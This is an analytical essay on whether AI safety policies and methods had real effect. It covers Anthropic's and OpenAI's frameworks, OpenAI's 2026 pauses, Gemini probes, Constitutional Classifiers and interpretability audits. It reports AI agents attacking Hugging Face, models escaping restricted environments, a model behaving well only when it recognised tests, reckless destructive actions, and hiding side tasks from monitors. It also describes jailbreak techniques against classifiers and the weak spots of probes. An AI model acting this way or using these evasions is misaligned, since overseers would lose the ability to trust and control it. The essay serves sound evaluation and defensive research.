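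The pressure worked less well on harder goals. Karnofsky reports that staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. At the next level, he says, the urgency disappeared because the goals seemed out of reach. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard of protection against hackers as "currently not possible". The link therefore partly happened. The policy probably pushed Anthropic to meet a demanding goal that it could reach, but not to prepare seriously for the levels above.

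### Imitation by other developers

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and counts this as a success too. OpenAI (2025) dates its framework to December 2023, so METR's forecast that more than one developer would soon have a policy came true on time. METR also forecast that the policies would be "reasonably strong", which is a matter of judgement.

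METR's survey of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted how many contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
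| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve developers promised some safeguards, but four had no conditions for halting development, which were central to METR's idea. The survey covers only written promises. Anthropic was one of the eight developers with conditions for halting, but version 3 of its policy, released after the survey, dropped its promise to pause.

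Developers did adopt safety frameworks, but METR and Anthropic share the credit. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. The UK government was also asking for much the same thing. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it published, puts "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for developers, and includes being prepared to pause. OpenAI described its planned framework in an update for the British AI Safety Summit, so it may have planned the framework partly to have something to show the government. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

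These causes are hard to separate because officials may have taken the idea from METR. METR's 2023 page mentions a speech on responsible scaling by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. If METR's advice influenced both Anthropic and the government, METR deserves more credit than either company's timeline would show. Dated correspondence between METR and British officials could settle whether its advice influenced the government.

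### Consensus at the thresholds

Anthropic says this part of the plan mostly failed, "although there was some of this effect". The company had expected a model to cross a clear line. Instead, its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but it had only a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

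Karnofsky is more positive. He thinks the policies had some success in getting developers to acknowledge greater risks and invest more in safeguards as their models improved. Both accounts can be true, because companies can agree that a risk is growing without agreeing to act together. The step Anthropic described, in which evidence at a threshold leads others to act, had not happened by February 2026.

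There was more talk of joint action later that year. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui connected this with warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. OpenAI had also just found that one of its models might have crossed a threshold, so the frameworks may have helped. But the theory of change was that test results would persuade people, and in 2026 people seem to have been persuaded in large part by actual incidents, which is a separate route to impact.

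### Government action, and the promise to pause

The link to government action partly happened. Anthropic counts laws in California, New York and the European Union that require frameworks as a success, but says federal action on safety has been slow and that politicians now care more about competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky similarly says that governments have come to require developers to have a policy, but have not come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, but such a law is still some way off.

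Anthropic never had to act on its promise to pause because, by its own account, it put the relevant safeguards in place whenever a model came close to a threshold. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, before reaching the levels where it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. On the grades of adoption, pausing reached only "promised in writing" at Anthropic.

| Link | Anthropic's verdict | Other evidence | Verdict |
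|---|---|---|---|
| The policy pushes Anthropic to build stronger safeguards | Success | Karnofsky's testimony supports this for jailbreak defences, but not for the highest levels | Partly happened |
| Other developers adopt similar policies | Success | METR counted twelve; the British government had also asked for them | Happened |
| Evidence at a threshold leads others to act | Mostly failed | Talk of a joint pause came later, after incidents | Did not happen by February 2026 |
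| Governments require the safeguards | Mixed | Laws require frameworks, but not the hardest protections | Partly happened |
| Anthropic keeps its promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready | Withdrawn as unrealistic for one company | Anthropic dropped it before it came due | Did not happen |

### The argument over version 3

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards such as ASL-3 remain firm commitments, while protecting model weights from theft by states is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it will grade itself.

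Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were at first mostly negative. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments, and companies that copied the original policy may now drop the promise too, without adding the new reports. Williams and Freund also argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. It could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Anthropic sets most of its own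 goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company would leave less careful ones in the lead and could make the world less safe. Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared a model to be over one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost and with little public benefit. He felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. He also thinks people work harder towards a goal that is difficult but possible. Williams and Freund viewed the change more favourably after studying it. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise that it would probably have used the exception to avoid keeping. They also welcome reports that cover models used only inside the company, and a new promise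 to try to match competitors' better safeguards where the cost is similar.

Neither side expected Anthropic to pause for long by itself, so they mainly disagree about whether a promise that the company will probably loosen is worth having. Karnofsky's testimony supports both sides. The promise must have had some force inside the company, because people would not have been tempted to shade assessments for the sake of a promise that everyone ignored. That force seems to have led to better safeguards at ASL-3, but mainly to pressure on the assessors at higher levels. This is a fair argument for changing the higher levels, but a weaker one for dropping the general promise. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paid an outside body to decide when a model had reached a threshold, though Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find.

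### What developers say when they change a framework

Anthropic announced the end of its promise to pause and explained it at length, but developers make many smaller changes with less explanation. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public framework version he could find from twelve developers, seven of which had at least two labelled versions. He traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

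Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment covers or how strongly it binds. Of these changes, 36% were clear from the accounts. For another 34%, the accounts identified the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, but not how it had changed. The accounts omitted the remaining 30%. Zhu's headline figure, that developers did not fully disclose 64% of material changes, is the sum of the last two percentages.

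Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version compared progress only with "historical rates", though the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3 of Anthropic's framework, and the company left 58 of them partly or wholly undisclosed in its account of the changes. One removed a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

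Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because some commitments might matter much more than others. Developers did not fully disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference is harder to dismiss, and it went the same way in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write accounts of the changes may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

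Claude, an Anthropic model, did the first round of coding, following written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. He then had the model repeat the whole task three times, re-examined the 249 rows where a new run differed from his codes, and gave those rows to fresh copies of the model that couldn't see his answers. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was disclosed was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

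Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly disclosed, so the 64% depends more on judgement than the 30% does. It also depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. When he counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the figure fell to 49%. No second person coded the documents independently, and all the models came from a company whose framework was in the study. Zhu published his data and coding instructions, so somebody else could check a sample by hand in a few days.

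### Changed words and changed conduct

Weaker wording in a safety framework doesn't prove that the developer has become less careful. When Anthropic moved protection against state-backed thieves from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, it removed a promise about the future and left its current defences in place. Practice can also change before the text does. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring to training runs it hadn't covered before and said it would revise its framework later, so someone comparing only the published versions would have missed the change.

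Much of the existing research has the same limitation. According to Zhu, the most thorough assessment of the frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. Those scores measure the quality of a document, so a company could score highly for a policy that its managers ignored. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Zhu also discusses, measures what developers disclose. By that measure, their transparency declined after an early improvement.

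Outsiders can easily check whether companies kept the voluntary commitment they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty, or 40%, had therefore not published one a year and a half after the summit. Publishing a document is also far easier than pausing a training run, so companies probably keep their harder promises less often.

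Developers' reports on themselves need the same care as other impact reports. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI reported on the commitments it had made at the earlier summits in Britain and Seoul, and cited its safety framework as progress. OpenAI had published the framework five months before the Seoul summit, so the commitment made there can't have caused it, though the framework can count as keeping that commitment.

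### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI gave outsiders a chance to see whether a framework could be decisive when costly. Its rules for catastrophic risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, have two main thresholds, High and Critical. At High, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it needs them while it is still developing the model. In the summer of 2026 it stopped work several times:

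| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | Internal work on its coming model Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks |
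| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | Both of the above |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Another model had got out of a restricted environment |

The decision of 7 August is the best evidence that the framework had an effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical. The pause applied to Astra, the model that the rule covered, even though Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A checker wouldn't expect that if the company had been responding only to the attack. However, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that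 week that the company was slowing its research to improve security, so a slowdown had begun before the decision. The framework very probably contributed to the decision about Astra, and the attack probably helped to make the new security rules as strict as they were.

There is weaker evidence that the framework caused the pause OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the threshold as joint reasons. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes the pause to a model's escape. The scope of the new monitoring supports Heath's account. OpenAI required monitoring for training runs with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High, so the rule for Critical models can't explain all of the requirement. The company also said its new approach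 went beyond the current framework. Either reason alone might have been enough for OpenAI to pause this training.

OpenAI paused training from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to resume once it had checked its fixes and tested them against attack. Those conditions concern the model's escape rather than a capability threshold, so the pause looks like a response to an incident.

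The September incident also tested a commitment OpenAI had made in August. Staff were expected to stop an activity if monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had put the monitoring into practice, but if this alarm was of the most serious kind, the company missed its deadline for stopping the run by about two hours.

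OpenAI wrote that these pauses brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring a run added about 20% to the computing power it used. Siddiqui reports that the company was short of computing power in September, which might have made slowing down more attractive. But a shortage doesn't explain why, in August, OpenAI stopped the work that failed its security rules and let other work continue.

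Customers were using Astra by 11 September, so the pause on 7 August delayed its release by five weeks at most. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like this. OpenAI's decision about Astra is some evidence against that prediction, though he could reasonably reply that five weeks is not significant. "Decisive when costly" arguably happened in part. The framework probably helped stop some work on one model for a few weeks, but nobody has seen it stop a major project for a year.

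METR can claim a share in the pause on Astra only if its idea contributed to OpenAI's framework and the framework contributed to the pause. Suppose, as a guess, that the first has a 70% chance of being true, and that the second has a 60% chance if the first is true. The chance that both are true is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why they consider a model safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north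 star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

This is more than a written promise, but outsiders can't yet tell how much more. They would need to see a finished safety case and a decision that the case changed. Developers were also not all moving in the same direction. Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic's old policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3 dropped that requirement in February.

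The 2024 proposal passes a hoop test, since it came two years before OpenAI acted. But OpenAI refers to aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases have a longer history, and could have taken the idea from those industries. OpenAI's existing framework is not an obvious cause either, because the new guidelines cover training runs whether or not a model has reached Critical. The timing suggests that the incidents led to the guidelines, since OpenAI went two years without adopting the idea and then published them within days of an escape. The guidelines also include a section on investigating such incidents.

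Earlier research explains why OpenAI chose safety cases over another remedy, though the incidents may explain why it acted when it did. The company had begun to move in this direction before the September escape, since on 18 August it was already asking for more evidence of alignment before it would start its largest training run. A draft of the guidelines from before July would show that the incidents only hastened an existing plan. A draft that cited the 2024 proposal would be good evidence that the proposal contributed.

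## Safety methods in deployed systems

Safety frameworks are public, but a company can run a detector inside a chatbot for years without outsiders knowing. Research teams often say that a developer "uses" their method, which can mean anything from citing it in a bibliography to relying on it as a reason to release a model. The grade "put into practice" is precise enough for a policy but too coarse for a method.

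| Grade of use | What the developer does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Mentions the method as background | A reference in a paper or system card |
| Tried | Tests it on its own models | Published results, or an engineer's account |
| Run in shadow | Runs it on real users' traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything | Dated figures from that traffic |
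| Active | Lets it refuse or hold up users' requests | A system card that identifies the method and the product |
| Relied on in a release decision | Gives it as a reason that a model is safe enough to release | A risk report or launch announcement whose argument depends on it |

Shadow running is easy to mistake for active use because both produce figures from real traffic. A method that researchers use to examine a model before release can also reach the last grade, even if it never runs on user requests.

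### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The x's are the d activations for one token. Engineers fit the w's and b to prompts labelled harmful or harmless. If the score passes a threshold, the system can refuse the request or run a more thorough classifier on it.

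Probes require almost no extra computation because they read activations the model already computes to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Why long prompts broke the earlier probes

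Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. These requests are hard to identify because a request to break into a server can look much like a request to protect one. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones made by inserting a request into whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

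A basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack request scores +10 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +4.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero catches the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, and the probe misses it.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to suspicious tokens, but 900,000 other tokens can still outweigh them. The probe that the team selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The amount of harmless code around the request therefore matters much less.

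| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe fitted to long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe switched to using its highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| The team's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
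| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The engineers couldn't just use the highest-scoring tokens, because among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will look suspicious by chance. The probe that did this (fourth row) flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, one probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tried. The argument for probes is that their error is close to that of the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team got its lowest error by letting a probe decide the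 clear cases and sending the doubtful 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

### What "informed" supports

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". They all did the work at Google DeepMind, so they should know whether the product has probes, and their colleagues would notice if it didn't. The sentence is good evidence that Google had probes active in at least one Gemini product by January 2026. It is also reasonable evidence that the research had some effect on those probes, although researchers have more reason to exaggerate their influence than to invent a product feature.

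The sentence is much weaker evidence about the selected probe. Google's engineers may have launched that probe unchanged, launched a simpler one after learning from the research that averaging fails on long prompts, or borrowed only the idea of passing doubtful cases to a larger model. "Informed" would be true in all three cases. "Successful" is also vague, since it could mean that the probes stopped attacks or only that they caused few complaints.

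The evidence shows that Google runs a probe against cyber misuse in Gemini, but is inconclusive on whether it is the probe from this paper. Google could settle this with one paragraph in a model card that named the products, the probe's design and what happens when it fires. To find out how much the research changed, a checker would need a launch document comparing the options, or an engineer's answer to "What would you have launched otherwise?"

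### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its own filters, which it probably built because of its safety framework. These Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. In an example from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write many example conversations, and engineers train the classifiers on them.

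The first generation, from 2025, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also added about 24% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation.

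They cut the cost by splitting the work into two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. If its score stays low, nothing else happens.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's, and a high final score means a refusal.

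The first stage never refuses anything by itself, so engineers can set it to flag things readily without annoying many users. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the two together caught more than either did alone.

### The fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

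The paper's own comparison of four systems makes the recent improvement look smaller:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

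The previous generation's flag rate was already down to 0.073%, so the 0.38% figure must describe an older version. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is 32%, but adding the probe raised the rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. A team would therefore be wrong to credit its probe with the whole fall from 0.38%. The probe's clearest benefit was to reduce computation by a factor of eight.

The paper calls the test a "shadow deployment", while Anthropic's summary for general readers refers to "one month of deployment" and a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If the system ran only in shadow, it refused no requests during that month. The 0.05% also includes any flagged queries that were harmful. The paper says the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", but it uses almost the same words for a system in a red-teaming test. A careful checker would therefore grade this evidence "run in shadow" and ask Anthropic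 when the system began refusing requests.

Based on later documents, Anthropic's classifiers fall in the top two grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 warns that "our classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses". Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as what "allows us to make it available to all users", so the release decision relied on them. But "classifiers" could mean the two-stage design, a later one or several at once, so a team that worked on the probe would need more specific evidence.

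The 0.05% figure may also no longer hold. It came from a system aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable's safeguards also cover cyberattacks, where harmless requests are much harder to tell from harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a "temporarily wider safety margin" against cyber jailbreaks while the company works on false positives.

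### Whether the classifiers prevent harm

A flag rate measures how much a safeguard burdens its users, and it barely changes with whether the safeguard catches rare, serious misuse. Suppose a system flags 5,000 of ten million exchanges, including all ten serious attempts to make a weapon. Its flag rate is 0.0500%. If it missed all ten but still flagged the other 4,990 exchanges, the rate would be 0.0499%.

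Red-teaming, in which people try to break the system, gives better evidence. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably stronger, but the number of vulnerabilities is too small to show by how much.

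Cunningham and colleagues report that paid attackers in the bounty programme for the two-stage system without a probe also failed to find a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A determined group seeking a weapon might work more like those experts than like bounty competitors.

Even a perfect red-teaming result would leave most of the last two links in the route to impact untested. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many dangerous people ask Claude for help, how many of them a refusal stops, or how many go on to use another company's model. Anthropic could find out part of this by having reviewers read a random sample of flagged exchanges and publishing the share that looked seriously dangerous, and by running a slower, stronger classifier on a sample of the exchanges that got through. No responsible company would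 run the textbook comparison of users with and without the safeguard, because it would mean removing protection against biological weapons from a random half of its customers.

For now, there is good evidence that the product gives fewer harmful answers under test conditions. Only an argument supports the claim that the risk of a catastrophe falls. The argument is sensible, because the classifiers make an attack slower and less certain to succeed, and some attackers will give up.

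### Interpretability's many routes to impact

Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a model. *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 ideas about how it would make AI safer, which Nanda says he collected in one to three hours. A small discussion group gave the highest rating to the idea that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research. The most controversial of the highly rated ideas was auditing, in which researchers look inside a finished model for signs of deception.

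Rohin Shah, who later worked on the Gemini probes, argued that auditing "does not have a great story for wins". If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds the model back and a less careful company releases a similar one. The audit would help only if it persuaded people who were still undecided about the danger and the time gained made a difference. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, to steer the model away from deception. Nanda worried that training against such a tool would break it, because the model would learn to satisfy the tool. A year later Shah added that he had undersold auditing, since a company that audits its models thoroughly might make its rivals less inclined to race.

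Nanda later wrote that it is better to have several theories in mind than to plan backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". That is good advice for choosing what to study, but it makes the field hard to check, because at least one of the 19 routes will nearly always seem to have worked. A checker should pick one route with a date and test whether it happened.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

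The sparse autoencoder is a good candidate for this kind of test. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would correspond to a concept in the model that people can recognise, such as "biology" or "anger".

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe, which can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

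The linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A detector that used a single dictionary item couldn't fit the first set. A detector that used about 20 items could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders did help the team spot accidental patterns in its data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing these patterns may have made the linear probes look better than they otherwise would have. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such patterns about as well. It also found no overall advantage for autoencoders over simple baselines, though this wasn't entirely independent confirmation, because two of the Google DeepMind researchers worked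 on both studies.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they stressed that they did not consider the tool useless. In December 2025 the team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer a model and would instead choose "proxy tasks", measurable jobs that stand in for a real safety problem, and try the simplest method first. The team judged that it had made serious tactical errors in 2024, when it spent much of its time on autoencoders. It had improved technical scores, such as the error in reconstructing activations, without knowing what error would be low enough to be useful.

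The claim that autoencoders would make better detectors of harmful intent had an actor, a test and a result, so it could be checked, and it failed. One commenter made the common objection to theories of change that nobody could have written one for Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

### Interpretability before a release

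Auditing, the route Shah had doubted, has progressed further. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it thought it was in one. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate then rose to roughly 8%. The Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this as its main example of useful interpretability.

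Anthropic has continued to use interpretability in its later assessments. Its summary of the Mythos 5 tests reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these were transgressive. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about four pages of "white-box analyses of model internals" under a heading about how far readers can rely on the alignment assessment. Steering was used for the same purpose with Sonnet 4.5. The November card for the 5.2 models also has a white-box section, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

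These analyses matter more as models get better at hiding things. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Researchers learn less from reading what such a model writes.

Showing that a release depended on these methods is harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". That assessment included interpretability, which therefore supports one claim in a published argument about risk. The report also bases its conclusion on several other claims, including Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would have held back a model if the white-box results had been worse, and the company released Mythos 5 even though the analyses had found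 something uncomfortable.

The link "a developer uses interpretability to audit a model before release" happened at Anthropic. But "white-box" is a broad label that can cover steering, probes and autoencoders, so a team that developed one of these would have to show that Anthropic used its particular method.

### Who should get credit for the probe

Linear probes are the interpretability technique with the clearest record of use in products, and they are older than most of the safety research that promoted them. Both the Google DeepMind and the Anthropic papers trace them to Alain and Bengio, who proposed them in 2016 to understand the layers of a neural network. Logistic regression, the method they use, is decades older. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to probes and called them "really simple, really boring".

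To assign credit for a deployed system, a funder can list its parts and ask what the engineers would have used in place of each one. This is more useful than crediting all the earlier work or only the last team. The table below gives possible answers for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. The last column is a judgement, except for the cost figure in its bottom row.

| Piece | Where it came from | Likely replacement |
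|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier on activations | Alain and Bengio (2016) | The same idea from somebody else, probably soon |
| Weighting the suspicious tokens | Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) | Attention was already standard in language models |
| Taking the highest average over short stretches of text | McKenzie and colleagues (2025) | Similar methods in text classification since at least 2014 |
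| Sending doubtful cases to a larger model | Viola and Jones (2001), for cascades in general | Several groups were already doing this |
| Combining these so that short examples are enough | Kramár and colleagues (2026) | Fitting the probe to long prompts, at 22 times the training cost |

The Google DeepMind team can't simply credit its design with reducing the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 3%, because the engineers could instead have trained an attention probe on long prompts. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% (bottom row). If they would have paid for that, the new design saved them money and perhaps some months of work, but had little effect on how many attacks got through. If they would have refused to pay, or not noticed the problem until after launch, the design may have made most of the difference.

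Every later probe descends from Alain and Bengio's paper, but fitting a simple classifier to a network's activations is such a natural idea that someone else would probably have published it within a year or two. For McKenzie and colleagues, the citation is good evidence of influence, because Kramár and colleagues describe taking their method and combining it with another. If the selected probe is the one in Gemini, McKenzie and colleagues contributed to a deployed safeguard, but the word "informed" doesn't establish whether it is.

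Interpretability research can also claim some credit for Anthropic's probes, which the company calls "a technique that builds on our interpretability research". But this isn't quite the route to impact that the field's supporters described in 2022, in which understanding a model makes it safer. A probe can work even if nobody understands how the model represents harm, because engineers need only labelled examples and a threshold.

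The two projects are better connected through their staff, since four of the seven researchers on the Gemini paper had also worked on the disappointing autoencoder project. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were surprised by how well linear probes did, and expected many practical uses for them in monitoring the most advanced models. The next year, Google had such probes in a product. A checker might reasonably conclude that the autoencoder project contributed to Gemini's safeguards by testing a simple baseline properly and finding that it outperformed the autoencoders. That would be a separate, unplanned route to impact, and it wouldn't show that the original one had happened. An email from before the project proposing to put probes into Gemini would be evidence against this conclusion.

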